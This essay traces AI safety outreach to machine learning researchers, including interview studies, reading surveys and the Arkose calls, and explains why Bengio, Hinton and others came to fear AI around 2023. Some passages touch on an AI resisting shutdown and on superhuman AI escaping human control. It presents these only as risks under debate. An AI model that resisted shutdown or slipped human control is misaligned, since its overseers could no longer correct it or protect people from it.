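When Gates described the progress since 2012, the neuroscientist replied that any curve that eventually flattens looks exponential at first. Image and language systems, the neuroscientist argued, did well within narrow limits and failed outside them. Nobody understood how they worked, so researchers would not know how to get past the limits of current methods. The neuroscientist thought general AI would need both new kinds of hardware and systems that perceive and learn while acting in the world, and was probably more than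 fifty years away.

Gates answered that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI did not understand their own systems but kept getting results that Gates would not have expected, and that this would probably continue. The neuroscientist called the results extremely impressive but remained sceptical, and admitted that this view might be biased by not wanting to do that kind of work.

The neuroscientist readily accepted the alignment argument, saying "Oh, I completely agree" and adding that no society or company could ever settle on what an AI's goal should be. Gates thought it would be hard to align a system even with one person. The neuroscientist agreed, and said that a powerful system nobody understood could cause a very long list of problems.

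The neuroscientist did respond to the memo story with a version of the common objection that nobody would design an AI that way, saying it seemed ridiculous to give a chief executive the goal of profit when the goal could be people's happiness. But the neuroscientist immediately added that any simple goal goes wrong in a large and complex system, and mentioned Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that follow three laws. Gates then stated the argument in general terms, much as Bostrom had, and presented the problem as a threat to humanity's existence. The neuroscientist did not dispute this and said that failures would be much worse in a general AI than in the image recognisers of the day.

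The neuroscientist, who had never heard of AI alignment, accepted nearly the whole case in half an hour. When Gates asked what it would take to work on the problem, the neuroscientist named strong evidence that general AI was near, or a sense that their own research was adding to the danger. Gates conceded both points, saying that computational neuroscience would not add much to the danger, which was not going to arrive in the next few years, and mentioned an estimate of about 2060. The neuroscientist called the problem "something to get to eventually", and Gates admitted to not doing technical safety research either. At the end, the neuroscientist reported no change of mind but had enjoyed the conversation.

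The two disagreed only about dates, and not by much, so better arguments about alignment would have made no difference. The neuroscientist was in effect arguing for waiting. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later, but nobody has reported how the neuroscientist reacted.

### What people reported five months later

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees two yes-or-no questions about the interview. Gates reports in *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* that 82 people replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take some new action in their work.

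The first figure is hard to interpret because Gates did not ask which beliefs had changed or in which direction. A researcher who came away thinking safety advocates were confused could truthfully answer yes. Among the 47 people who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the other 35. If the interviews had worked mainly by convincing people, those who accepted the argument should have reported lasting effects more often. Perhaps they had thought about the subject before and had less to learn.

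There was also no comparison group of similar researchers whom Gates had not interviewed. OpenAI announced its image generator DALL·E 2 between the interviews and the follow-up, and some researchers may have credited their interviews for changes that the announcement helped cause.

None of the 12 people who took new action had told Gates that they might be interested in alignment research. They had either said no or not answered the question. Of the 13 people who had expressed interest, 11 replied to the follow-up, and none of them had done anything new. This could be chance. If everyone had a 15% probability of acting, there would be about a one in six chance that nobody in a group of 11 acted. Still, a researcher saying "I might be interested" at the end of a conversation is evidently not much help in predicting whether they will act.

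A new action could also be as small as mentioning the subject to a colleague. The follow-up shows that many researchers will listen to the argument and remember it, but Gates never established how many of the 12 changed their research or moved into safety.

### Could anyone predict who would be interested?

Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, spent more than 40 hours looking for traits that would predict how a conversation would go. People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, which was the most encouraging result for outreach to eminent researchers. The correlation between acceptance and university rank was −0.37 among 67 people, where a lower rank number means a better university. Those who accepted both arguments also had a higher average h-index. Age made little difference.

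That correlation is moderate, and Gates tested a great many pairs of variables without correcting for the correlations that would appear by chance. Differences between subfields were so erratic that Gates did not trust most of the data, though reinforcement learning researchers seemed more receptive than computer vision researchers.

People were rarely concerned unless they believed that general AI would arrive. None of those who said flatly that it would never happen showed any interest in alignment work. But these views were not completely fixed. Of the 30 people who said at some point that it would never happen, nine also gave a date for it in the same conversation, and in the four transcripts that Gates checked, they gave the date second.

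The best predictor of a lasting effect was whether people said, at the end of the interview, that they had changed their mind about something. Of the 58 people with an answer, 24 said yes, and the correlation with reporting a lasting effect was 0.49. Interviewers can use this answer to decide whom to contact again, but not whom to approach in the first place, since it comes only at the end of the interview. Neither people's forecasts for general AI nor their opinions of the two arguments predicted whether the interview would have any effect.

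### Which readings researchers liked

Gates then worked with Collin Burns, a doctoral student in machine learning, on a pilot study of written and recorded introductions to AI safety. They sent authors from three leading machine learning conferences a survey that took about five hours, and 28 people finished it. Each of them rated eight pieces for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Combining the three ratings gave this order, from most to least preferred:

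1. *More Is Different for AI*, by Jacob Steinhardt, by then a machine learning professor at Berkeley
2. A talk by Gates on what the 97 interviewees had said
3. An essay by Sam Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, on why his colleagues should engage with AI safety
4. *Frequent Arguments About Alignment*, by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI
5. *Of Myths and Moonshine*, by Stuart Russell
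6. A talk on current alignment work by Paul Christiano, who had worked on the subject at OpenAI
7. An essay by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning
8. A talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy

The last three were favourites among effective altruists, and Gates and Burns thought all three were excellent. The researchers complained about philosophical approaches and the emphasis on fear and extinction. They asked for experimental evidence and less speculation, and said they would rather hear from AI researchers.

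There are several reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Everyone received the pieces in a set order, so a bad impression of one could have affected how they judged the next. The participants knew that Gates was running the survey and would pay them, although Gates thought they were happy to criticise. Most importantly, Gates and Burns measured which pieces people liked, not which ones changed anyone's view of the danger. Cotra and Carlsmith were among the most direct about catastrophe, and readers may have preferred the other pieces because agreeing with them required believing less.

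Gates judged that after five hours of reading, two of the 28 were highly interested in alignment, six were fairly interested and two were actively annoyed. Gates wrote that the ratio of highly interested to annoyed people was "not great" and would have to improve before any expansion.

### A student and his professors

Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, began talking to academics about AI safety as a master's student and continued during his doctorate in Tübingen. He estimated that he spoke to between 100 and 200 people, counting long discussions, invited talks and chats beside a poster titled "AI safety introduction – questions welcome". He kept no systematic record, so his findings are based on his impressions.

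Most people were more open than he had expected. They took him more seriously when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing what goes on inside a neural network, than when he began with human extinction. Doctoral students tended to ignore the blog posts he sent them but would consider papers, and he found *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* one of the most useful. Many academics worried more about governments and criminals misusing AI than about AI systems doing harm by themselves.

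Many people asked how they could contribute. But doctoral students have to publish, and they knew that AI safety was not yet an established academic field. Often they preferred to redescribe their current topic to sound like safety research. Hobbhahn admitted that he had done this himself, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers had worried that the researchers with Musk-funded grants were doing the same.

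Even people who agreed that the problem was serious and knew they could help rarely changed what they did, though Hobbhahn knew of some who had entered the field because of conversations with him. Later, after a year of talking mostly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, he made a rough guess that probably fewer than one in ten had started to spread the message or meaningfully changed what they did. These people could act on their concern without publishing papers on safety, and there is no reason to expect academics to have done better.

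The conversations had become much easier over about three years. Hobbhahn thought he might have got better at them, and that as a doctoral student he now had more credibility. He could also point to respected academics in the field and to clearer written explanations. AI systems had also become capable enough for people to picture the danger. These changes happened at the same time, so we can't tell from his experience how much of the new openness came from outreach and how much from progress in AI.

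### Technical problems, familiar speakers and no pressure

Hobbhahn and Gates largely agreed that researchers want a problem close to their current work. Hobbhahn suggested that people in reinforcement learning work on reward design and that people who trained neural networks study what happens inside them. Gates thought that many interviewees, when asked about working on alignment, took the question to be whether they were free to add a related project to their existing research. Few were considering a new career. Amodei had reached a similar view in 2016, after sceptics who disliked Bostrom's version of the problem welcomed one they could write a paper about.

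The drawback is that a researcher recruited through a technical problem may work on that problem and never address the danger that motivates it. Someone who learns about AI safety as a question of how image recognisers handle unusual pictures can spend a decade on that question alone. Hobbhahn accepted this risk because even people who never switched topics would review papers, teach students and decide on grants, so it mattered a good deal whether they thought safety was reasonable or a billionaire's science fiction.

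Researchers also said they wanted to hear from other researchers, but the reading survey only partly supports this. Gates, who was not an AI researcher, ranked second, ahead of Christiano, an AI researcher who ranked sixth. However, Gates's talk reported what AI researchers had told Gates, so the audience was in a sense hearing from their colleagues.

Hobbhahn began by trying to convince people, and nearly every conversation felt like a failure because hardly anyone reorganises their life after one talk. He was also less willing to hear criticism. Later he only tried to explain why some people thought AI safety mattered, which left listeners free to draw their own conclusions, and he received better feedback. Gates compared the interviews to therapy, in which the relationship between two people affects how open they are, apart from the quality of the arguments. Gates had also presented the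 interview as a request for the researcher's opinions, which probably helped because most people enjoy giving them.

Nobody has tested this advice by randomly assigning researchers to different approaches. Gates and Hobbhahn also belonged to the same community and knew many of the same texts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. They disagree about how well detailed arguments work. Hobbhahn found that arguments as detailed as Cotra's usually worked well, but her essay came second from last in the reading survey. Hobbhahn was explaining the ideas in person and could skip whatever bored his listener, which may be the main advantage of a conversation over an essay.

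### Would it work on eminent researchers?

Most of the people in these studies were not eminent. Only three of Gates's 97 interviewees were full professors, and Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful. Hobbhahn found professors and postdoctoral researchers the most dismissive group, whereas Gates found more sympathy among people with more citations and at better universities.

The two findings are compatible. Gates compared mostly junior people, so even those with a high h-index for their age could be doctoral students. Gates also spoke only to people who had answered the email. A professor who thought questions about the future of AI were a waste of time would have deleted it, but would have found it harder to avoid a student presenting a poster. Hobbhahn suspected that his own low rank was part of the problem. He also thought that professors' status depended on their existing subject, and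 that they had seen too many waves of excitement about AI come to nothing.

The head of a large laboratory also probably won't find time to read for five hours for a fee, as a student might. Gates doubted that even the five specially chosen interviewees, who were generally more senior and had already thought much more about alignment than the rest, would have agreed to talk without the money. Gates also warned that experienced researchers have more complicated status hierarchies than outsiders can see, and thought most people would be badly suited to approaching these researchers.

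Hobbhahn's students were afraid that safety research would leave them without publications or a job. Eminent, tenured professors have much less to fear and are freer to change topics, but they still have to want to. David Duvenaud, a machine learning professor at the University of Toronto, agreed to be named in the interview Gates published as *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022). He was already worried that machines might make themselves more powerful and leave humanity with no say in its future. He thought AI might be able to do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well in five or ten years, though it could well take longer.

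Duvenaud was nevertheless working on a different area of machine learning, which he hoped would improve simulations of things like the weather. He said he would not have chosen it if he were trying his hardest to build general AI. He found it a fun niche with satisfying problems, and he could work on it without needing a giant engineering team or forsaking his family. He called the choice "almost a lifestyle issue" and guessed that status was probably his strongest motive. He would have learned little from any argument about risk. He had been drawn to the edge of the AI safety world by the people in it, whom he admired for being honest with themselves. If other professors are like him, the prospect of good colleagues and an interesting problem will persuade them more than an hour of argument.

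### The Field Building Hub and Arkose

In July 2022, Gates founded an organisation to build on the interviews. In *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2022), Gates invited applications from people who wanted to run projects such as outreach to researchers, and offered $200 for a successful nomination. The money came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. Gates stopped hiring within days, and the Hub closed early in 2023.

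*Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* describes other problems besides the loss of the Hub's funder. The Hub had promised to take on projects that other people suggested and to train newcomers in field-building, but did little of either. Gates found hiring and evaluating people stressful, and preferred the projects already under way. The Hub's main products were the analysis of the interviews, 72 more anonymous transcripts and the reading survey. Gates did not properly assess the Hub's impact, and gave laziness as the reason.

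Gates's next organisation, Arkose, had the narrower purpose of offering individual calls to mid-career machine learning researchers and engineers. Its early money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances. On the calls, staff introduced the catastrophic risks, discussed which safety research was closest to the person's own, and suggested jobs, grants and papers. Arkose often stressed to academics that AI safety was a legitimate field with papers at top conferences, and it told professors about funds open to applications.

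Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke to 311 people, nearly all of them once, for an average of 37 minutes. It sent 200 to 500 invitations a week and reported that 2.3% got a response. About half of the participants (52%) filled in a form straight after the call, and 78% of those said it had sped up their involvement in AI safety. If the call did nothing for those who didn't fill in the form, the share for all participants is about 41%.

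In an earlier breakdown of 86 answers, Arkose reported that 62% expected the call to put them up to three months further ahead, 14% expected to gain between three and twelve months, and three people (3.5%) reported a significant change in direction. Taking the middle of each range gives an average expected gain of about two months per person, leaving out the three who changed direction.

The calls were cheap. In its last appeal for money, Arkose said that $200,000, added to what it still had, would pay for another 300 to 800 calls, or somewhat more than $250 to $670 each. If a few hundred dollars brings a professor into AI safety two months sooner, it is a bargain, even though two months sounds tiny. But the two-month figure is weak evidence, because participants estimated it themselves minutes after a friendly conversation, and "involvement" could mean just reading one paper a week. Also,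 only 179 of the calls came from cold emails to conference authors, so some of the other participants may already have been on their way into the field.

Arkose closed in 2025 because it could not raise the $200,000. It had applied to every major funder interested in this kind of work, and several had said it was close to meeting their standard. The funders gave little or no explanation for turning it down. Victoria Brook, who had taken over from Gates as director, guessed that they might have worried about clumsy outreach making senior researchers less interested in AI safety. When readers asked whether Arkose had tracked participants' later careers or publications, it cited privacy and offered only a graph of what people said they had done after six months.

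## Why Bengio, Hinton and others changed their minds in 2022 and 2023

The neuroscientist who accepted nearly all of Gates's case in March 2022 wanted strong evidence that general AI was near before acting. Many researchers got something like that evidence within a year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. By May 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were warning publicly that AI might end humanity. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who disagreed with their warnings.

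The timing suggests that the new AI systems persuaded Bengio and Hinton, though both had heard about the danger years earlier, and some of their students and colleagues were already worried. At least four explanations are possible, and they differ in who we should expect to change their minds and when.

| Possible cause | When people would change | Who would change |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments alone | Soon after meeting a good version of the argument, so at dates scattered over many years | Anyone who engaged with it, whatever AI could do at the time |
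| Advances in AI alone | Together, soon after a striking new system | People who had never heard the arguments, as readily as people who had |
| Earlier arguments that advances made urgent | In two steps: agreement without action, then action after an advance | Mainly people who had accepted the argument but thought it concerned the distant future |
| Respected colleagues | Soon after someone they admire | Friends, students and former supervisors of those who had already changed |

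### Bengio before ChatGPT

In 2013 David Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, with Bengio as one of his supervisors. He was already afraid that AI would wipe out humanity and hoped the experts had good reasons not to share that fear. He later told Canadian parliamentarians that "nobody was really thinking about it" and that researchers feared raising the subject would hurt their careers.

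Krueger described what followed in *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir in his newsletter, The Real AI. Around the start of 2015, he recalls, Bengio said that people were worried because they "read too much science fiction". Bengio went on Radio Canada to play down the danger. He then sent his research group the broadcast, along with an article that Krueger remembers as criticism of the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Krueger replied that he mostly agreed with the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In person, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

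Bengio had signed the open letter himself, so it would seem odd for him to circulate attacks on it. But the article he shared may have been the one in Popular Science. Krueger mentions in his email that the article's author had admitted to underplaying the institute's interest in superintelligence, and Popular Science did so in its update. If so, the article presented the letter as an answer to hysteria in the press, and Bengio could have signed the letter and shared the article for the same reason, to counter that hysteria.

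Bengio encountered AI safety repeatedly before he changed his mind. He attended the 2017 Asilomar conference and signed its principles, but he worked on nearer-term problems. He helped start the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI, and he wanted rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He later read and evaluated a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people may lose control of machines whose objectives differ from their own.

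In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls understanding Russell's argument intellectually without taking in what it meant for his own career. He carried on as before, partly because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would enjoy great benefits long before then. The systems in his laboratory were also so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He expected future AI to work quite differently, and so thought nobody could yet design safety mechanisms for it, a reason close to Ord's point about nearsightedness. He was glad that some people studied safety, and went back to trying to get neural networks to reason deliberately.

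Bengio had read a respected colleague's book making the case for AI safety. He mentions no flaw in it, yet he had changed nothing about his work. This is evidence against the idea that arguments alone change minds.

### Bengio after ChatGPT

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how often it worked. He thought it had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and it could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. GPT-4 was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, which he had thought was what AI still lacked. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had mainly used more computing power and more or better data, without changing any basic principle.

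Bengio had also been working for over two years on a new way to train large networks that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. He concluded that if language was nearly solved and he could see a route to the rest, human-level AI could not be a century away. He cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

In March 2023 Bengio signed the open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he explained that progress had accelerated unexpectedly and that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". Judging by the order of events in his essay, he read more widely about AI safety only after signing. That reading convinced him that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

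He described the combination in an interview that autumn, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. Russell's book had made him realise that safety was not easy, and when his timeline changed, "one plus one equals two". Multiplication may describe it better than addition. Let $a$ be the probability that researchers will be unable to control a superhuman AI, in a given person's opinion, and let $s$ be the probability that such an AI will arrive soon enough to matter to that person's work. Then

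$$\text{concern} \approx a \times s$$

Suppose a book raises $a$ from 0.1 to 0.5, and a new AI system raises $s$ from 0.05 to 0.9. Concern, the product of $a$ and $s$, starts at 0.005. The book alone would raise it to 0.025 and the system alone to 0.09, but together they raise it to 0.45. These numbers are invented, but when two causes multiply, the effect of each depends on the other, so nobody can say what share of the result each one produced.

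Even without the book, Bengio would very likely have found Russell's argument in the spring of 2023, since he was reading about AI safety by then anyway. If so, his earlier reading saved him perhaps a few months.

### What stood in his way

Bengio thinks the evidence was only part of his difficulty. He had built his identity around doing something useful for humanity, and accepting the danger meant accepting that his work might be contributing to a disaster. He told TIME it was like learning you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". He writes that people in that position tend to push the thought away or look for reassuring arguments, and that he had been "looking the other way" himself. He had a 20-month-old grandson and sometimes wished he could go back to not thinking about the danger.

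This account helps explain why so many of the academics whom Hobbhahn and Gates met accepted the argument and did nothing. A better-written argument wouldn't have removed the obstacle. But the account doesn't explain why Bengio changed his mind and others didn't, since Hinton and LeCun had invested just as much of their lives in neural networks. A sceptic can also reply that fear for a grandchild distorts judgement too. Bengio partly concedes this, writing that his own thinking probably still contains biases and asking people on both sides to consider the feelings behind their certainty.

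### Did Krueger prepare the change?

Krueger is the obvious candidate for a colleague who changed Bengio's mind, since he had argued with him for years. In the Obsolete interview, Bengio recalled that Krueger had been very concerned about these questions as a student, but said that he himself "didn't really pay too much attention". Krueger is one of 15 people Bengio thanks at the end of his essay, so the two were in touch by the time Bengio was writing it.

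Bengio sent 11 emails in one discussion, so he had paid the argument some attention. He may have forgotten how closely he once engaged with it, or may mean only that it had no effect on him. Either way, he already knew the argument by 2023. He had rehearsed the objections in front of his own students, had read Russell, and knew a former student who could tell him what else to read. His case fits the third row of the table best, although we can't tell from it how much longer he would have taken to change his mind without Krueger.

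### Hinton held half the view in 2015

Hinton's opinions before the advances are easier to establish because a reporter recorded them. In 2015 he gave the main talk at a Royal Society meeting in London, where Nick Bostrom also spoke. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes their conversation afterwards. Hinton expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" and placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless" because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

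The reporter then asked him whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother for biological reasons, but less intelligent things have rarely controlled more intelligent ones. He gave nearly the same answer, using the same example, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* in December 2024, while in Stockholm to collect a Nobel Prize in physics.

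Nobody needed to persuade Hinton in 2023 that a superior intelligence would be hard to control. He had thought so since at least 2015, but had continued his research because he did not expect such an intelligence before 2070.

### What Hinton noticed

Hinton tells several stories about what changed his mind. In one, he had been sending journalists rude one-line replies, and told Fox News that it was "an oxy moron". Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, reports that Hinton asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It answered that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", it added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished. In Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*, the system that explained a joke was instead PaLM, a Google language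 model from 2022.

Hinton gave a more technical reason in late 2023, in Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*. A human brain runs on about 12 watts, while large AI models use enormous amounts of electricity, so he had tried to design a system that worked more like a brain. His version used less power, but it learned less well and could pass on its knowledge only slowly, as a teacher does with a pupil. Identical copies of a digital model can run on thousands of computers, learn different things and share all of it by exchanging the strengths of their connections.

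Bengio's essay gives the rate of human speech as about 39 bits a second. At that rate, it would take about 13,000 years to pass on the 16 trillion bits in a model with a trillion connections, each stored in 16 bits. Hinton concluded that digital intelligence might be the better kind. He said he had believed the opposite the year before, "and the year before that, and the 48 years before that".

Hinton had thought until then that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, which is consistent with what he told Bostrom. Now he thought it might take only 5 to 20 years. He left Google in May 2023, partly because of his age and partly because, as Brown reported that week, he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

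### Whether anyone persuaded Hinton

In these interviews Hinton credits his change of mind to the systems he used and his own research, not to a conference, a book or anyone who tried to convince him. He signed the 2015 letter, but his name is not on the published lists for San Juan or Asilomar. In Stockholm he said he wished he had worried sooner, and that most people "just don't think about that problem until it gets close". He named Alan Turing, who wrote in the early 1950s about machines taking control, as someone who had seen the danger early.

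Roger Grosse, a fellow professor at Toronto who also worked for Anthropic, urged Hinton to speak up about his concerns. Hinton already had them, so Grosse probably influenced what he said in public more than what he believed. Bengio and Hinton did not persuade each other. Bengio told TIME that they had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other", and he had signed the pause letter weeks before Hinton left Google. In his essay, Bengio credits a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May with explaining the advantages of digital hardware, which gave him another reason for a view he already held.

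Bengio and Hinton, who are old friends, changed their minds within a few months of each other, apparently separately, which is what we would expect if advances in AI were the main cause. Hinton's case supports that explanation better than Bengio's does. But Hinton already believed that a more intelligent AI would be hard to control, and someone who believed the opposite could have been delighted to see ChatGPT explain the same joke.

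### Hofstadter and Aaronson

Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and machines, won a Pulitzer Prize and drew many people into AI. Hofstadter had been a prominent critic of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. But in a 2023 interview, excerpted in *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, he said that the pace of progress had caught him off guard. He was not sure that AI would destroy humanity but called it "certainly conceivable". He said it might also just make humanity insignificant beside something as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches.

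In The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth*, Hofstadter explains that he had never thought a network that passes signals in only one direction, from input to output, could think deeply. GPT-4 seemed to be doing so, and he concluded that he had been naive.

Hofstadter's alarm was older than the headlines implied. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, the forum post that made the interview widely known, notes that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. His main fear then was that the human mind might turn out to be shallow enough for engineers to copy. He had hoped he was mistaken, but ChatGPT and its successors seem to have confirmed that fear. He said he felt overwhelmed and depressed, and there is no sign that he then took up safety research.

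Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, announced on his blog in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, that he would spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. He had known Yudkowsky and his circle for about fifteen years without joining their cause. He had objected that researchers need either experiments or precise mathematical questions to make progress, and that AI safety offered neither. By 2022, language models gave researchers something to experiment on, and OpenAI's alignment staff offered him a job.

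His best-known project there was a hidden watermark to show that an AI had written a text. A language model gives each possible next word $i$ a probability $p_i$ and normally picks one at random. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the preceding words produce a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the system picks the word with the largest

$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

To a reader without the key, each word still turns up with probability $p_i$, so the writing is no worse. Someone with the key can check whether the chosen words have suspiciously high values of $r_i$.

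Aaronson's method for watermarking AI-written text is an elegant way to detect cheating students and propaganda, but it has little to do with an AI that escapes control. He did not share Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster. Years of argument had not persuaded him to work on AI safety, and advances in the models were not enough either until somebody made him an offer. His move into the field shows that an eminent scientist can redirect his work without being very frightened, if the field offers a problem that suits him.

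### People who moved before the advances

Eric Horvitz commissioned his panel on long-term AI in 2008, about 12 years before language models could have changed anyone's mind. He thought the subject deserved study but never showed much sign of fear, so he is evidence that a researcher can support safety work without first seeing a striking advance in AI or changing their mind about its dangers.

Stuart Russell is a stronger case. By 2015 he was one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters within AI, and he made his case mainly by argument. He had studied how physicists reacted to the prospect of nuclear weapons, and he told The New Yorker that nobody had shown why the problems Bostrom described were not real. But even Russell appealed to progress in AI, saying that nearly all his contemporaries had seen advances they didn't expect and mentioning a video of a four-legged robot regaining its balance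 after a kick.

Krueger had changed his mind in the same way as Bengio, ten years earlier. In 2007 a fellow student told him that AI would be the most important event in human history. Krueger was persuaded but assumed it was probably a century away. In late 2012 he watched Hinton's online course on neural networks, which covered the image recogniser AlexNet and a program that generated rambling text one letter at a time. He decided that AI was a couple of decades away and that he had to join a deep learning group.

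AlexNet was enough to persuade Krueger, but his supervisor, who understood such systems far better, was not persuaded until GPT-4. Krueger may have been quicker because he had no career in the field to defend. Or he may have been right by luck, since many people have seen a clever demonstration and wrongly concluded that human-level AI was near.

### LeCun's reasons

LeCun stayed unpersuaded, despite having had about as much exposure as anyone to both the arguments for AI safety and the advances in AI. He signed the 2015 letter, debated superhuman AI in Montreal that year and went to Asilomar. He was a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, is a friend of Bengio, and led AI research at Meta while the company built large language models.

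He has two main reasons. The first is that he thinks language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI. People and animals learn how the world works by watching it and acting in it, and he thinks a system trained mostly on text lacks the model of the world it would need to plan. If he is right, ChatGPT was an impressive product but gave researchers little evidence of how soon AI would match people.

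LeCun's second reason is that engineers choose an AI's objectives. In 2023 Toronto Life quoted him repeating his point from Montreal, that AI systems won't have destructive emotions "unless we build these emotions into them". He expects future systems to pursue objectives within limits their designers set. He also expects engineers to improve those limits by trial and error, as they did with jet engines, which nobody could have made safe before they existed.

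Some details of the first argument have turned out to be wrong. In January 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no text explains why an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. ChatGPT could answer such questions before the end of the year. He could still be right that other methods will work better, and he was convinced enough to leave Meta in late 2025 to pursue them. But if his methods succeed, they will bring human-level AI closer, so this argument concerns which systems to worry about as much as whether to worry.

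The second argument is harder to settle. Bostrom's reply about self-preservation still applies, so LeCun's limits would have to exclude every harmful way of reaching a goal, including resisting shutdown. Designers have found that difficult even with simulated robots. Like Amodei's faith in testing, the comparison with jet engines depends on early failures being small enough to learn from. LeCun can reply that engineers have managed this with every other dangerous machine.

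Bengio and LeCun may disagree less than they appear to. According to GZERO Media, Bengio thinks they both accept that an existential risk is possible but differ on when it might come and whether industry can contain it. LeCun's public remarks, however, are much more dismissive of the risk than this suggests.

### Others who saw the same systems

Like LeCun, Nick Frosst was not persuaded by Hinton. Frosst was Hinton's first employee at Google's Toronto laboratory and later co-founded Cohere, a company that sells language models. He agrees with Hinton about most things, but says that language models only predict the next word and "don't have the potential to go rogue". Frosst and LeCun should have been among the first to follow Hinton if admiration for a colleague were enough to change a researcher's mind.

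An advance can also surprise a researcher without changing their mind. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, who went to San Juan a few months later, said that it would take at least twenty years of research before a machine could describe the content of a picture. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for pictures. Poggio told The New Yorker that the system only made automatic associations and did not understand what it saw, though he allowed that human intelligence might be the same thing.

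Bengio had believed that neural networks lacked deliberate reasoning, Hinton that they lacked the brain's superior way of learning, and Hofstadter that they lacked a design that could support deep thought. Each changed his mind after seeing a system that seemed to have the missing feature or not to need it. LeCun thought the networks lacked a model of the physical world, and a chatbot could do little to show him that he was wrong. The same release could therefore shorten one expert's forecast by decades and leave another's unchanged. Experts can also change their test after a machine passes it, as Poggio did.

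Expecting human-level AI soon doesn't guarantee concern either, since a person may be content for machines to take over. In 2015 Richard Sutton gave a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, far sooner than Hinton expected. But according to Bengio, Sutton has argued that putting humanity ahead of intelligent machines is a kind of prejudice, an idea Bengio said gave him "the creeps".

### How far to trust the memories

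Most of this evidence is what people later said about themselves. In 2024 Bengio told a Canadian magazine that in the 1990s "only a few nuts like me were saying we needed to be careful" (University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024)). But in his 2023 essay he said that for most of his career he had not thought about harmful uses, and Krueger remembers him dismissing the danger in 2015. In the interview he may have been thinking of worries about advertising, which the article also mentions, but anyone who read only that interview would think he had warned of AI's dangers early on.

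Bengio's accounts of his earlier forecast also vary. In the essay it is decades to centuries, but he told The New Yorker Radio Hour in 2023 that he and most of his colleagues had expected human-level AI in "maybe" 50 years. These statements don't quite contradict each other, but they aren't a reliable measure of how far he moved. Journalists have also introduced errors. The BBC reported that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, a word he says he never used.

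Sources also differ slightly on when David Duvenaud turned to AI safety. When Gates interviewed him in early 2022, he was worried but working on something else, yet Toronto Life wrote in late 2023 that he had begun to specialise in AI safety two years before. He had feared that he would look like an "end-of-the-world street-corner guy" and that his students would struggle to find jobs. He was heartened when thousands of researchers signed open letters in 2023, which suggests that colleagues at least affect how safe people feel doing work they already want to do.

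These slips don't all favour the same explanation, but scientists have a reason to say they followed the evidence, since that sounds better than giving in to a persistent student. Krueger, like other persuaders, would naturally like his decade of argument to have counted for something. Records from the time are much more reliable than either side's later account. The two most important here are the New Yorker's report, which shows what Hinton thought in 2015, and Krueger's email, which shows that Bengio's group was discussing the problem that year. Neither can show what the two men would have thought in 2023 if nobody had raised the subject with them.

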